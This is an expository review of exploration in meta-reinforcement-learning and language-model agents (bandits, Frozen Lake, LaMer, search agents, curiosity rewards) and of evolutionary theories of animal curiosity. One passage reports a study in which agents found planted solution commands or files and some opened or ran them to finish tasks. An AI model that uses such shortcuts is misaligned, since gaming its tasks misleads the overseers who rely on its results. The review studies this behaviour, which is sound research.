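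Their agent is built on Llama 3.2 3B, a language model with about 3 billion parameters, which they adapted to estimate the value of each action. The agent takes the action with the highest estimated value. The model's input, called the context, is a record of the latest actions, observations and rewards, divided into small units called tokens. The context has a fixed maximum length and is the agent's only memory of the task.

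Rentschler and Roberts trained the model by Q-learning, using the history in its context in place of the current state. They used one discount factor for steps within an episode and another, $\gamma_{\text{episode}}$, between episodes. When $\gamma_{\text{episode}} = 0.9$, an action that reveals useful information gets a higher value because the agent can expect more reward in the next episode. Only reward from the current episode counts when $\gamma_{\text{episode}} = 0$.

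The experiments used two kinds of task, a three-armed bandit and Frozen Lake. Each bandit episode was a single pull with a reward of 0 or 1. Frozen Lake is a small grid with holes in the ice, where the agent earned $1/t$ for reaching the goal in $t$ steps. After each episode, a new task replaced the old one with probability $1/n$, so each task lasted $n$ episodes on average.

The table gives the total reward per block, scaled so that random actions average 0 and an oracle scores 1. The context is fixed at 1,024 tokens when block length varies, and the mean block length is fixed at 30 when context length varies.

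| Setting | Three-armed bandit | Frozen Lake |
|---|---|---|
| Mean block length 30, context 1,024 | 0.704 | 0.670 |
| Mean block length 10 | 0.509 | 0.441 |
| Mean block length 3 | 0.325 | 0.254 |
| Block length 1 | 0.043 | −0.050 |
| Context 256 | 0.792 | 0.120 |
| Context 128 | 0.574 | 0.047 |
| Context 64 | 0.547 | −0.001 |
| Context 32 | −0.052 | – |

The bandit scores of 0.043 and −0.052 are within the margin of error of random play. With blocks of length 1, the bandit changes after every pull, so nothing the agent learns can help it. An agent that cannot remember its pulls cannot learn from them either. The first two conditions are therefore necessary almost by definition, and the experiment mainly measures how quickly performance falls as they weaken.

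The amount of memory the agent needs depends on the task. The bandit agent still scored 0.547 with a context of 64 tokens, while Frozen Lake needs a much longer context because its episodes are longer. A longer context did not always help, since the bandit agent did better with 256 tokens than with 1,024.

Rentschler and Roberts also recorded where the agent went in ten trials on the same Frozen Lake grid. In the first three episodes, it spent 85% of its steps on the starting square and one neighbouring square, about 9% in holes and essentially none at the goal. From the eighth episode on, it spent about 0.2% of its steps in holes and 2.1% at the goal. These numbers fit better with the researchers' remark that the agent gradually expanded outward from the start than with their description of its early behaviour as wide exploration. It seems to have learned which squares were dangerous and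 then gone further. In some trials it never found the goal, and in the worst failures it kept walking into walls.

### Exploration without credit for later episodes

Setting $\gamma_{\text{episode}}$ to 0 removes the third condition. In Frozen Lake, the score then fell from 0.670 to 0.408, which is still well above random play. In the bandit, the score did not fall appreciably.

The Frozen Lake score is not very surprising, because exploration there can lead to reward within the same episode, as it could in Empty Rooms. Falling into a hole also earns 0, the same as staying at the start. In the bandit, each episode is a single pull, so with $\gamma_{\text{episode}} = 0$ the model learns only to predict the next reward. Its training does not count the information gained from a pull as part of that pull's value.

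Rentschler and Roberts explain the bandit result by comparing it to Thompson sampling, a 1933 method. Russo, Van Roy and colleagues (2017), in *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling*, describe it as a way to balance immediate performance against gathering information. In a bandit, the player keeps a probability distribution for the value of each arm. Before each pull, it draws one value at random from each distribution and chooses the arm with the highest draw. It then uses the result to update the distributions.

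Suppose each of two arms has a chance of paying that is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Arm A has paid on both of its pulls, and arm B is untried. The estimated chance is 3/4 for A and 1/2 for B, so a greedy player chooses A. A player using Thompson sampling chooses B a quarter of the time, because that is the probability that B is the better arm. As results accumulate, this player's random draws of each arm's chance vary less, and the player settles on one arm.

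Thompson sampling therefore explores without a bonus and without planning beyond the next pull. But it does not calculate the value of information. It would never pull Wang and colleagues' informative arm, because that arm is never the best one.

A network that learns to predict reward would normally output the average reward it expects, not a random draw. Rentschler and Roberts suggest that irrelevant details in a long context shift the model's estimates, making them behave somewhat like draws from a distribution, an effect they call pseudo-Thompson sampling. As evidence, they ran the agent several times on the same bandit, with different random experience in its context each time. Its choices varied widely between runs at first and became more consistent as it gained experience.

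### A greedy player would look similar

A purely greedy agent, which never gives up expected reward for information, could also try several arms and then settle on one. Before the first pull, all three arms look equally good, so any small shift in the estimates decides which one the agent picks. With the same beliefs as in the example, an arm that fails once has an estimated 1/3 chance of reward, while the untried arms are still at 1/2. The agent therefore moves to another arm, and keeps moving until one gives a reward.

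Greedy play also scores well in short bandits. Duan and colleagues tested such a player, and its total rewards with five arms were:

| Pulls | Greedy | Thompson sampling | RL² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6.6 | 5.7 | 6.7 |
| 100 | 74.8 | 74.7 | 78.7 |
| 500 | 380.6 | 402.0 | 401.6 |

Thompson sampling clearly beats greedy play only in the longest bandit. Rentschler and Roberts's bandits lasted 30 pulls on average. Their agent scored 0.704, beating Thompson sampling's 0.614, but they did not compare the agent with a purely greedy player, which might have scored just as well.

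This matters because they treat total reward as the best measure of exploration. *When Greedy Wins* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found that a player can earn more reward while exploring less well. In its five-armed bandits, greedy play earned an average reward of 0.91 per pull over the first 50 pulls, against 0.77 for Thompson sampling. Yet in a quarter of its runs, the greedy player never chose the best arm between pull 50 and pull 300, which never happened with Thompson sampling. Even over all 300 pulls, the average rewards were nearly equal, at 1.01 and 1.00.

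Chen and colleagues also trained a language model on the rewards from these bandits. Its average reward over 50 pulls rose from 0.55 to 0.81, while the share of its choices that were greedy rose from 49% to 78%.

A transformer, the type of network Llama is, can learn to do Thompson sampling if it is trained to predict the right thing. *Supervised Pretraining Can Learn In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes a transformer that learns to predict the best action instead of the reward. If its predictions are accurate, the probability it gives each action is the chance that the action is the best, so choosing actions with those probabilities amounts to Thompson sampling. Rentschler and Roberts's model estimates rewards and takes the action with the highest estimate, so its training does not produce Thompson sampling in this way.

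A direct test would keep the results from the current bandit fixed and change only the irrelevant part of the context. If arm A had two successes in two pulls and arm B was untried, Thompson sampling would pick B in about a quarter of the runs, while greedy play would never pick it. Without such a test, the bandit result does not show that the agent seeks information when later episodes get no credit. Wang and colleagues' informative arm would be a harder test, since neither greedy play nor Thompson sampling would choose it.

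### Exploration in the training data

Rentschler and Roberts's objective contained only task reward, but their training data came from uniformly random actions. Every arm of every bandit therefore appeared about equally often, so the model never had to find good experience itself. The title, *Exploitation Is All You Need... for Exploration*, accurately describes the objective but not the whole training process, because the designers supplied the exploration.

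They also filled the agent's context with random experience before each test, but did not say whether that experience came from the task being tested. If it did, the agent started with information about the task that it had not gathered itself. The agent's first choices in the bandit varied, which suggests that the experience came from other tasks.

RL² agents generate their own training data, and this can lead them to stop exploring. Norman and Clune (2023), in *First-Explore, then Exploit*, trained them on bandits in which the first arm always gave a reward of 0.5 and the others averaged 0, though some were much better. In four of five training runs, the agent learned to pull only the first arm, collecting 50 over a lifetime of 100 pulls. The average over all five runs was 56.1, compared with 123.3 for Thompson sampling. When the first arm gave 0 instead, so that exploring did not lower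 the expected immediate reward, RL² did well.

Norman and Clune's explanation is that an untrained agent cannot yet use what it finds. Trying other arms is worthwhile only if the agent then reliably returns to a good one, which it doesn't do early in training. Exploring therefore lowers the agent's total reward, so training discourages exploration before the agent has learned to exploit. In the earlier example with an untried option and 50 episodes, trying that option is worthwhile only if the agent goes back to a good option in at least a fifth of the remaining episodes.

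All three of Rentschler and Roberts's conditions held in these bandits, so the conditions are not sufficient, and Rentschler and Roberts acknowledge that they may not be. Training on random data should avoid this problem, because the data would still include every arm, even those the model gives a low value. But random actions rarely succeed in tasks that need a long sequence of correct steps, so the model would have little reward to learn from.

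Norman and Clune's solution trains two policies. One maximises the reward of its own episode, and the other explores and gets credit when the first does better in the following episode than it has so far. After training, the researchers choose how many exploratory episodes to run before switching to exploitation. This method averaged 127.7 in the same bandits without any reward for novelty. The task reward itself therefore favoured exploring, and RL² failed because of how training proceeded.

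Adding a novelty bonus does not always solve the problem. Norman and Clune also tested HyperX, which adds a bonus for novel states and gradually removes it during training. In mazes where most of the reward locations were traps, HyperX earned 0.07 on average, while perfect play would earn at most 0.64. The two-policy method earned 0.47. RL² agents earned exactly 0 because they learned to spin in place.

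In other tasks, a novelty bonus makes a large difference even to agents with memory. In *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory*, Malegaonkar, Patil and Christensen (2026) trained agents to follow an invisible path across a grid. A step off the path sent the agent back to the start, but the path stayed the same for the rest of the episode, so the agent could use what it learned from each mistake on its next attempt. The five types of agent with memory succeeded in only 14% to 20% of episodes when they trained on task reward alone. With a novelty bonus during training, the best type reached 63%.

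The researchers then penalized the agents 1/128 for every step off the path. An episode lasted at most 128 steps and reaching the goal earned 1, so an agent that reached it would still have a positive total reward however often it had strayed. Yet without a novelty bonus, every type of agent fell to 0%, staying on known safe squares. With either of two novelty bonuses, the two best types recovered to between 55% and 59%, even though one bonus was smaller than the penalty.

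The type of memory also mattered. The bonus raised success from 17% to 63% for one of the newer memory designs, but only from 14% to 17% for the LSTM, the older kind of recurrent network that Wang and colleagues had used. On the invisible path, agents with no memory gained nothing from either bonus, and with one of them their success rate fell from 6% to 0%. *METTA* (2026) also reports a benefit from better memory. Its agents, whose memory adapts more flexibly than that of RL², generalised much better to kinds of simulated robot task absent from their training.

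## Language-model agents trained across repeated attempts

RL² trains one policy on the reward from several episodes. Since late 2025, researchers have applied this idea to language models that solve puzzles, shop online and answer questions. The model keeps a text record of its earlier attempts and reads it before trying again. Most language models for these tasks train on single attempts, so they can't earn reward by using what a failed attempt reveals about the task.

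If training across attempts makes a model explore more, its early attempts should reveal more about the task. Higher success in later attempts is weaker evidence of exploration, because the model may only have learned to use its record of earlier attempts better.

### Credit for what a failed attempt teaches

Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents*, trained Qwen3-4B, a language model with about 4 billion parameters, by a method they call LaMer. The model gets up to three attempts at each task, always from the same starting state, and stops once it succeeds. The return for an action at step $t$ of attempt $n$ is

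$$G_t^{(n)} = g_t^{(n)} + \sum_{m=n+1}^{N-1}\gamma_{\text{traj}}^{\,m-n}\,g_0^{(m)}$$

Here $g_t^{(n)}$ is the discounted reward from step $t$ to the end of the same attempt, $g_0^{(m)}$ is the discounted reward of a whole later attempt, and $N$ is 3. The discount between attempts, $\gamma_{\text{traj}}$, is normally 0.6. Success gives a reward of 10. Ignoring discounting within attempts, an action in the first attempt is therefore credited with 10 if that attempt succeeds, 6 if the second does and 3.6 if the third does.

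After a failed attempt, the model receives a prompt to identify its mistakes and write an improved plan. This reflection goes into the model's context along with the earlier moves. The model's weights stay fixed between attempts, so one attempt can influence the next only through this text. Training also improves the reflections, using the reward from the next attempt.

In Sokoban, the model pushes two boxes onto targets on a 6 × 6 board. In MineSweeper, it opens the safe cells of a 6 × 6 board with three hidden mines, and opening a mine ends the attempt. In Webshop, it looks for a product that fits a description. GiGPO was the strongest of the four single-attempt methods that Jiang and colleagues tested. For each update, GiGPO used 24 separate attempts at a task, while LaMer used eight series of up to three attempts. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved within one, two and three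 attempts.

| Task and attempts allowed | Untrained model | Single-attempt training (GiGPO) | GiGPO given the record at test time | Multi-attempt training (LaMer) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban, one | 6.8 | 41.6 | – | 42.4 |
| Sokoban, two | 9.8 | 43.6 | – | 52.0 |
| Sokoban, three | 12.9 | 44.1 | 47.9 | 55.9 |
| MineSweeper, one | 4.5 | 52.0 | – | 44.1 |
| MineSweeper, two | 6.6 | 54.9 | – | 66.4 |
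| MineSweeper, three | 8.6 | 55.1 | 60.4 | 74.4 |
| Webshop, one | 1.4 | 73.4 | – | 67.8 |
| Webshop, two | 2.1 | 74.6 | – | 84.4 |
| Webshop, three | 2.3 | 75.2 | 74.0 | 89.1 |

The fairest comparison is with the GiGPO agent that also had a record of its earlier attempts. When that agent failed its first attempt at MineSweeper, it succeeded within two more tries about 18% of the time, compared with 54% for LaMer. Access to the record therefore explains only a small part of LaMer's advantage.

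LaMer also did better on harder boards, by about 10 percentage points on the Sokoban boards with the most boxes and 5 on the MineSweeper boards with the most mines. In ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores, the model trained on four kinds of chore and was then tested on two new ones. It cooled an object and put it away in 81.0% of cases, compared with 58.1% for single-attempt training, and placed two objects in 50.2%, compared with 36.0%. The new chores resembled some of the training chores, which included heating an object and placing a single one.

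### Gathering information or using it

On MineSweeper and Webshop, LaMer did worse than GiGPO on the first attempt, as one would expect from an agent that gives up some immediate reward for information. LaMer's objective counts a first success as 1, a second as 0.6 and a third as 0.36. By that measure, LaMer scores 0.60 on MineSweeper, while GiGPO scores 0.54, or at most 0.57 with the record.

But LaMer also trained on only a third as many first attempts per update, so its lower score may not reflect deliberate exploration. When Jiang and colleagues repeated the experiment with a Llama model, the multi-attempt agent was ahead from the first attempt, by 47.7% to 39.1% on MineSweeper and 17.6% to 5.9% on Sokoban.

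In Sokoban, the whole board is visible and the rules are in the prompt. The model has no hidden facts to discover, so its improvement between attempts must come mostly from correcting bad plans. In MineSweeper, by contrast, a failed attempt reveals where a mine is.

LaMer's advantage on Sokoban and Webshop did not appear in another group's experiments. In *MAGE*, Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained the same base model with LaMer and with GiGPO, but used the model's long-reasoning mode, which Jiang and colleagues had switched off. In the final episode, LaMer scored 0.688 against GiGPO's 0.719 on Sokoban and 0.703 against 0.797 on Webshop. LaMer was slightly ahead on ALFWorld, with 0.898 against 0.883.

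Yang and colleagues instead reward each attempt for its improvement over the previous one. Without discounting, these rewards would sum to the last attempt's reward, so early successes would add nothing to the total. With their discount of 0.6, a first success keeps some value. Their method reached 0.773 on Sokoban and 1.000 on Webshop. Training across attempts can therefore beat training on single attempts in this setting too, but the result depends on how the objective weights the attempts.

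Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL*, measured exploration more directly. They trained Qwen3-8B on five games, including Wordle and Blackjack, with three attempts per game and one point for each success. They tested it on two games it had not been trained on, a maze and the code-breaking game Mastermind. They prompted the model to use what it had learned in earlier attempts, but did not add a separate reflection step.

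| Measure | Untrained model | Single-attempt training | Multi-attempt training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success on third attempt, maze | 0.22 | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| Success on third attempt, Mastermind | 0.27 | 0.21 | 0.59 |
| New states visited in second attempt, after one failure | 1.64 | 4.11 | 4.69 |
| New states visited in third attempt, after two failures | 0.94 | 1.27 | 1.48 |

Multi-attempt training led to more exploration after failure, but single-attempt training produced about four fifths of the increase in the second attempt. The remaining difference is 0.58 states, and Lin and colleagues give no margin of error for it. The difference in success on Mastermind is much larger. Training across attempts therefore seems mainly to teach a model to use its earlier experience, and to add a little exploration.

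### Searching again without feedback

In all of these tasks, the model finds out whether it has succeeded. Xiao, Yuan and colleagues (2026) removed this feedback in *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Self-Reflection for Agentic Search*. Their model answers a question by searching Wikipedia, reflects on its answer, and then searches and answers again. During training, each answer earns a reward if it exactly matches the correct one. At test time, the model isn't told whether its answer is correct and must decide for itself whether to change it.

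With a base model of 7 billion parameters, this method answered an average of 46.0% of questions correctly across seven question sets. Search-R1, which trains on single attempts, answered 42.1%. With 3 billion parameters, the figures were 41.4% and 34.7%. Extra rounds of reflection at test time helped Search-R1 only slightly.

In one comparison, Xiao and colleagues isolated long-horizon credit, the third of Rentschler and Roberts's conditions. They kept the repeated attempts and rewarded every answer, but gave an attempt no credit for the answers that came after it. The average fell from 46.0% to 43.8%. Crediting early attempts with later success therefore helps, and it may do so by encouraging the model to search more broadly or to leave itself a more useful record.

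They also tried giving the first attempts no reward of their own, as E-RL² does. The first two attempts were exploratory, and only the last two earned reward.

Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 43.2% on ASearcher, a set of questions that need long chains of searches, but fell on all seven other sets, from 46.0% to 44.2% on average. Xiao and colleagues call these experiments preliminary. The pattern is plausible, because a free search is less useful for a simpler question, and leaving out half the rewards gives the model less to learn from.

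### Variety is not investigation

Jiang and colleagues base their claim that training across attempts induces exploration partly on a measure of variety. They let an agent attempt the same task many times, group identical sequences of states and actions, and calculate the entropy of the resulting distribution:

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i$$

where $p_i$ is the share of attempts that follow sequence $i$. If eight attempts are all the same, $H$ is 0. If all eight differ, it is $\log 8 \approx 2.08$. The multi-attempt agent had higher entropy than the single-attempt agent, but the untrained model had the highest of all, and it solved very few tasks. Training across attempts therefore preserved more of the variety that was already there.

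Entropy also doesn't measure whether an agent is learning. An agent that opens MineSweeper cells at random has high entropy, while one that always opens the most informative cell may have entropy close to zero because it makes the same choices every time.

*Sampling Is Not Curiosity* (Amayuelas, Piękos et al., 2026) makes this objection to much recent work on language models. It gives the example of two agents studying a new material. One proposes many hypotheses, tests them in arbitrary order and adds the failures to its context. The other predicts what each experiment would show under competing hypotheses, runs the most informative one and revises its hypotheses. Both produce varied actions, but only the second chooses experiments based on what it expects to learn.

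They reserve the word "curious" for agents that meet four conditions, and they propose a behavioural test for each. LaMer's results go only part of the way:

- The agent must predict how its environment will respond to its actions. Jiang and colleagues did not ask the model what a click would reveal and score its answers.
- Its predictions must improve through the current interaction. LaMer's success rises between attempts, which suggests that something improves, but it need not be the model's predictions.
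- It must choose actions for the improvement it expects from them. Entropy cannot test this, and a lower first-attempt score has other explanations.
- The improvement must outlast the context in which it arose. Here LaMer has some evidence in its favour. When Jiang and colleagues kept only the reflections and deleted the record of moves, success after three attempts on MineSweeper rose from 74.4% to 80.5%. The reflections therefore preserved useful information after the original observations were gone, though they too must fit into the context.

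Amayuelas and colleagues acknowledge that meta-reinforcement learning complicates their argument, and they cite LaMer as an example. When the relevant computation may be hidden inside a network, they recommend concluding that curiosity has not been demonstrated, rather than that it is absent, and their recommendation is reasonable for LaMer.

Their third condition requires more than a need for exploration. An agent must prefer the more informative of two similarly rewarding actions, and lose that preference when researchers remove its intrinsic reward. An agent trained only on task reward has no intrinsic reward to remove, so it cannot pass this test. Even the network of Wang and colleagues, which gave up expected reward to learn which arm was best, could not pass, because its investigation was instrumental and the definition excludes instrumental investigation.

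MineSweeper would allow a direct test of instrumental investigation. Three mines on 36 cells have only 7,140 possible arrangements, so a computer could work out how risky and how informative each click is. If an agent uses its first attempt to investigate, it should accept more risk for information on that attempt than on its last, when there are no later attempts in which to use what it learns.

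The reflections are not a reliable substitute for such a test. In one example from Jiang and colleagues, the model recommends a cell because it is "not adjacent to any already revealed cells", then describes the same cell as adjacent to one showing a 2.

### Using a model's own predictions as a curiosity reward

A language model constantly predicts what comes next, and its predictions can improve as its context grows. Elmoznino, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026), in *Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?*, asked whether this improvement could supply a curiosity reward. Normally, rewarding learning progress means retraining a predictor after every observation. A model that learns from its context avoids this cost, because one can compare its predictions with and without a given observation:

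$$r_t = \sum_{t'>t}\big[\log \rho(s_{t'} \mid h_{t'}) - \log \rho(s_{t'} \mid h_{t' \setminus t})\big]$$

Here $\rho$ is the predictor's probability, $h_{t'}$ is the history before observation $s_{t'}$, and $h_{t' \setminus t}$ is the same history without observation $s_t$. The agent earns reward for an observation to the extent that the observation makes later ones easier to predict, so the agent earns nothing for random noise.

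The answer depends on whether actions change the agent's situation. Suppose the agent walks through a maze it already knows perfectly but sometimes slips. Seeing its current position still helps predict its next one, so it earns reward without learning anything about the maze. Elmoznino and colleagues prove that no reward calculated from a finite number of the predictor's probabilities can match the information gained in every environment of this general kind.

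This problem disappears in experiments where each trial starts afresh. On average, the reward is then no higher than the information gained, and it approaches that amount as the series of trials gets longer.

They tested this in three environments of that kind, with no task reward. In one version of Mastermind, the game secretly replaced one colour in the agent's guesses with random colours, which made the feedback unreliable. Agents rewarded for surprise found out less about the code than agents that guessed at random. The reward for improved prediction still worked well.

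In principle, in-context predictions can supply a curiosity signal. But the predictors were transformers trained specifically for these environments, and Elmoznino and colleagues warn that the probabilities of large general models are often poorly calibrated. Many tasks for language agents also fall outside the favourable case, because editing a file or opening a web page changes what the agent sees next. The experiments also do not test whether curiosity emerges, because the designers chose the reward.

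### Adding a curiosity reward while the model works

*CURIO* (Feng, Yu and colleagues, 2026) combines a hand-designed curiosity reward with a task reward. The model writes up to 25,600 programs to improve the best solution to a single problem, such as packing 26 circles into a square, and updates its weights from the programs' scores as it goes.

A second network tries to predict the model's next internal state from its present one and the token it has just written. Wherever the model picks a token other than its most probable one, the prediction error adjusts how strongly training reinforces that choice:

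$$\tilde A_t = A_t + \eta\,b_t$$

$A_t$ comes mainly from the task score, and $b_t$ is the prediction error, normalized to a mean of zero. The weight $\eta$ falls from a starting value to a minimum during the run. When $\eta = 0$, the method is the same as the control, which learns from the task alone.

Feng and colleagues compared the two on six mathematical problems with models of 8, 14 and 235 billion parameters. The curiosity reward improved the average result on five problems at every size and made no difference on the sixth, circle packing. Some gains were tiny, such as a drop from 0.380918 to 0.380880 on an Erdős problem where lower is better. The largest was on the Hadamard matrix problem, where the biggest model's score rose from 0.785 to 0.928. Each figure is an average of three runs, and the paper doesn't report how much the runs varied.

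With the 14-billion-parameter model, the researchers tried starting weights of 0, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.8. A weight of 0.3 worked best on three of the problems, while 0.5 worked best on two others and on a task of removing noise from biological data. The largest weight, 0.8, did worse than the control on some tasks. The researchers then used the best weight for each task in the main comparison, which may make the results for this model look better than they should. This is less of a concern for the gains with the other two models.

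A moderate curiosity reward improved on task reward alone, but a large one could interfere with the task, as other hand-designed bonuses can. This reward tracks the model's own internal states, so it would not meet the first condition of Amayuelas and colleagues. Feng and colleagues caution that a large prediction error does not establish that the model has had a new idea. They also found more variety among the programs, but their measure compares only length, number of lines and the characters used.

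### Habits learned from human text

The recurrent network of Wang and colleagues started with random weights, so it learned to pull the informative arm from the bandits it trained on. The Qwen and Llama models had already learned from large amounts of human text, including many accounts of people experimenting and changing their approach after a failure, so some of their exploration may imitate people. LaMer's results are compatible with this, since the model's behavior was most varied before reinforcement learning and the reflection prompt included a request for a new plan.

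Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026), in *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, found that such habits can be surprisingly weak. They placed complete solutions where agents would come across them. In 97.5% of runs in AppWorld, a simulation of everyday apps, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b saw a help page stating that a certain command returns the solution, but it used the command in only 0.5% of runs. On command-line tasks, three models came across a solution file in 79% to 81% of runs but opened or ran it in only 37% to 50%. A language model reviewed the transcripts of two of the models and found no case where the agent suspected a trap.

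Fine-tuning affected this behaviour. A model fine-tuned only on AppWorld used the solution there in 3.7% of runs, compared with 6.3% for the same model fine-tuned on a broader range of tasks. Giving agents a file-editing tool also made them less likely to look at a solution they had come across, even when their fine-tuning had never included that tool. Engländer and colleagues think this habit comes from pretraining.

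They do not establish whether pretraining produces curiosity that later training suppresses, or whether curiosity never develops. This is hard to test because models fresh from pretraining cannot yet work as agents. Their experiments also did not include models trained across repeated attempts, so it is unknown whether such training would make an agent more likely to open the file.

A model that tries something new after a failure may be following a pattern from human text, or it may have learned that exploring increases reward over three attempts. It might also value finding things out for its own sake. Its behaviour would look the same in each case on tasks where new information is useful, so the behavioural results don't show why it explores.

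Varying the discount between attempts would help to separate the first two. If models with the same pretraining made more informative first attempts when later rewards counted for more, the difference would come from the training across attempts. Jiang and colleagues varied this discount and found that 0.9 worked best on MineSweeper and 0.6 on Sokoban and Webshop, but they compared only success rates, not how informative the first attempts were.

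## What the results imply about the origin of intrinsic motivation

The usual evolutionary explanation of animal curiosity runs as follows:

1. Exploring raised fitness, on average, in the environments where an animal's ancestors lived.
2. The animals could not work out in each case whether exploring would pay.
3. Genes can pass on a reward more readily than a learned policy.
4. Selection therefore gave animals a reward for exploring.

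Singh and colleagues hold this kind of view. Their simulations show that selection can favour such a reward, but not that animals meet the premises. If each animal learned to like exploring during its own life, we also wouldn't need selection to explain why it likes exploring.

### Evidence that animals are born curious

In the 1940s and 1950s, many psychologists thought that animals learned to be curious. According to Clark Hull's influential drive theory, all behaviour serves bodily needs such as hunger, thirst, sex and the avoidance of pain, either directly or through learning. On this view, exploring would be a secondary reward, which an animal came to enjoy because it often led to food.

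Several findings did not fit. Harry Harlow reported in a 1950 paper that rhesus monkeys would work for hours on mechanical puzzles without reward. The paper apparently introduced the term "intrinsically motivated". Under some conditions, hungry rats explored an unfamiliar space instead of eating, and rats crossed electrified grids to reach new places. Monkeys pressed a bar for a chance to look out of a window.

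These findings show that the motivation is strong, but learned tastes can be strong too, so strength alone doesn't show that it is inborn. Singh and colleagues give two better reasons to think it is. First, children explore very soon after birth, before exploring could often have brought them food or comfort. The psychologist Daniel Berlyne made a similar point about exploratory behaviour in 1966. Second, learned rewards lose their effect when food no longer follows them, whereas the opportunity to explore keeps its effect without food.

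The behaviour of the monkeys at the window also suggests that they inherited a reward for seeing something new, or something that works very much like one. A reflex to approach new things would not teach a monkey to press a bar, but such a reward would. An inborn expectation that new sights lead to food could teach it too, at least for a while, but that expectation should weaken as one view after another brings no food.

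Animals that cross an electrified grid do not necessarily want information they cannot use, since the space beyond might contain food or an escape route. *Subjective functions* (Gershman, 2025) describes a more telling experiment from 1974, in which pigeons chose between two options. One always led to food. The other led to food half the time, and a green light came on first if food was coming and a red light if it was not. The pigeons preferred the second option, even though it halved their food. When the lights no longer predicted anything, the pigeons strongly preferred the first.

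The lights could not help the pigeons get food, so calculating future meals would not lead them to this choice. Curiosity could explain it, but so could other mechanisms. Gershman suggests that the pigeons underestimate the value of the uncertain option, so on average it turns out better than they expect. Pigeons make this choice mainly when the delay between light and food is long, which fits his account because a long delay should make their estimates less accurate. The green light may also have become attractive simply because it came before food.

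### Whether exploring raised fitness

Singh and colleagues say that "appropriately cautious" exploration helps an animal to forage efficiently and to escape when it has to. The caution matters because exploring doesn't always help. In the earlier example, trying the untried option lowered the expected return in short lifetimes, and in the dark-room experiment the best reward penalised unpredictability. Exploration could have raised fitness only under some conditions, and we can't measure how often ancestral environments met them.

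An indirect test is whether curiosity is strongest where it should be most useful. The writer Gwern Branwen lists the conditions that make it useful in *AIs May Not Need Sleep or Play* (2023). The environment has to contain novelty that evolution has not already dealt with, but not so much that new knowledge is useless. The animal has to be able to use what it learns, remember it, and live long enough for the benefits to outweigh the effort of learning it. Branwen argues that if any of these conditions is missing, curiosity is no longer useful and so does not emerge.

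The simulations agree fairly well with this list, since agents without memory or recurring tasks gained nothing from exploring. Branwen's evidence from nature is more mixed. Plants are never curious, as Branwen says, but the claim that herbivores are not very curious is doubtful. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (Belikov, 2026) cites an experiment in which bumblebees, which live on nectar and pollen, rolled small balls without any external reward. Branwen's observation that the young are more curious than the old fits better, though limited cognitive capacity may also explain some of children's exploration.

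Human goals are harder to connect with fitness. Gershman doubts that reproductive fitness explains much about how people choose their goals, and mentions a man who set a record by visiting 46,495 pubs. He also describes an experiment with four- and five-year-olds in a room with pencils attached to the wall. Most took a pencil within easy reach when an adult asked them to fetch one, but they tended to go for pencils they had to jump for when the adult suggested making a game of it.

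A defender of the evolutionary explanation can answer that only the general disposition had to raise fitness, not every goal it leads to. Jumping for a pencil teaches a child something about jumping, and visiting pubs may be a side effect of a disposition that was useful elsewhere. This answer is reasonable, but it makes the premise hard to test because it could explain almost any strange goal.

### Animals that cannot calculate the benefit

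In *Information, evolution and utility*, the economists Samuelson and Swinkels (2006) explain why limited knowledge could lead selection to favour rewards for actions. They ask why people enjoy eating and sex for their own sake if only descendants count in evolution. In their model, an agent accepts or rejects an option, such as a chance to eat, and then either succeeds (for instance, by surviving long enough to reproduce) or fails. Success has a utility of 1 and failure 0, while accepting the option has a utility of $y$ whatever the outcome.

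Let $\Delta$ be the true amount by which accepting changes the chance of success, and let $\delta$ be the agent's estimate of it. The best rule for fitness is to accept whenever $\Delta > 0$. The agent instead accepts whenever

$$y + \delta > 0.$$

If the agent uses its information flawlessly, $y = 0$ is best, and it needs to care only about success. Samuelson and Swinkels prove that, apart from special cases, $y = 0$ is best only in this situation. An agent that makes mistakes does better if it likes or dislikes the action itself.

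The model works just as well if the option is to investigate something. Suppose an animal equally often comes across three kinds of places, and underestimates the benefit of investigating each:

| Place | Estimated effect on the chance of success | True effect |
|---|---|---|
| Thicket | −0.05 | +0.10 |
| Cave | −0.20 | −0.10 |
| Fruit tree | +0.50 | +0.90 |

Without a liking for investigation, the animal goes only to the tree and misses what the thicket offers. If that liking, $y$, is between 0.05 and 0.20, the animal goes to the thicket and the tree and stays out of the cave, which is the best it can do. Setting $y$ to the animal's average underestimate, about 0.22, would send it into the cave. The large error about the tree raises this average but doesn't affect any choice, because the animal would go there anyway. As Samuelson and Swinkels point out, the utility has to correct the agent's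 mistakes about choices where the agent is nearly indifferent.

The same model can just as easily produce fear, because the best $y$ would be negative if animals overestimated the benefit of investigating. Samuelson and Swinkels expect evolution to have made people especially afraid of dangers they cannot safely learn about from experience. Their argument therefore predicts that animals will have some feelings about intermediate actions, but whether those feelings include curiosity depends on which mistakes the animals make.

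In the theory of exploration, an agent that plans as if its beliefs will never change ignores the value of information. That value is never negative for an ideal planner, so ignoring it can only make the agent undervalue exploration. Animals that plan this way would benefit from liking exploration. But animals can make other mistakes, and the recurrent network with two levers explored too much at first.

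Samuelson and Swinkels add that an action's utility should cover only the benefits that the agent doesn't already understand. An animal that likes sex and knows that courtship leads to it needs no separate liking for courtship. By the same reasoning, animals that better understand what knowledge is good for should need less curiosity, yet monkeys and people are among the most curious animals. This may be because clever animals can also do more with what they learn, or because even people are poor at predicting which knowledge will be useful.

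It is also not obvious which animals are unable to calculate, because even a tiny brain can do some planning. According to Belikov, a bumblebee has about a million neurons and seems unlikely to estimate the future benefits of rolling a ball. But *Portia*, a jumping spider with about a tenth as many, takes long detours to reach prey it can no longer see.

### What genes can pass on

Selection can adjust a taste fairly easily. If some animals like carrots a little more than others, selection will favour those whose liking leads to the best results, however complicated the effects of carrots on health. Building in knowledge of those effects would be much harder. Samuelson and Swinkels estimate that basic grammar would fit into a couple of dozen pages, whereas even today's limited knowledge of nutrition would fill thousands.

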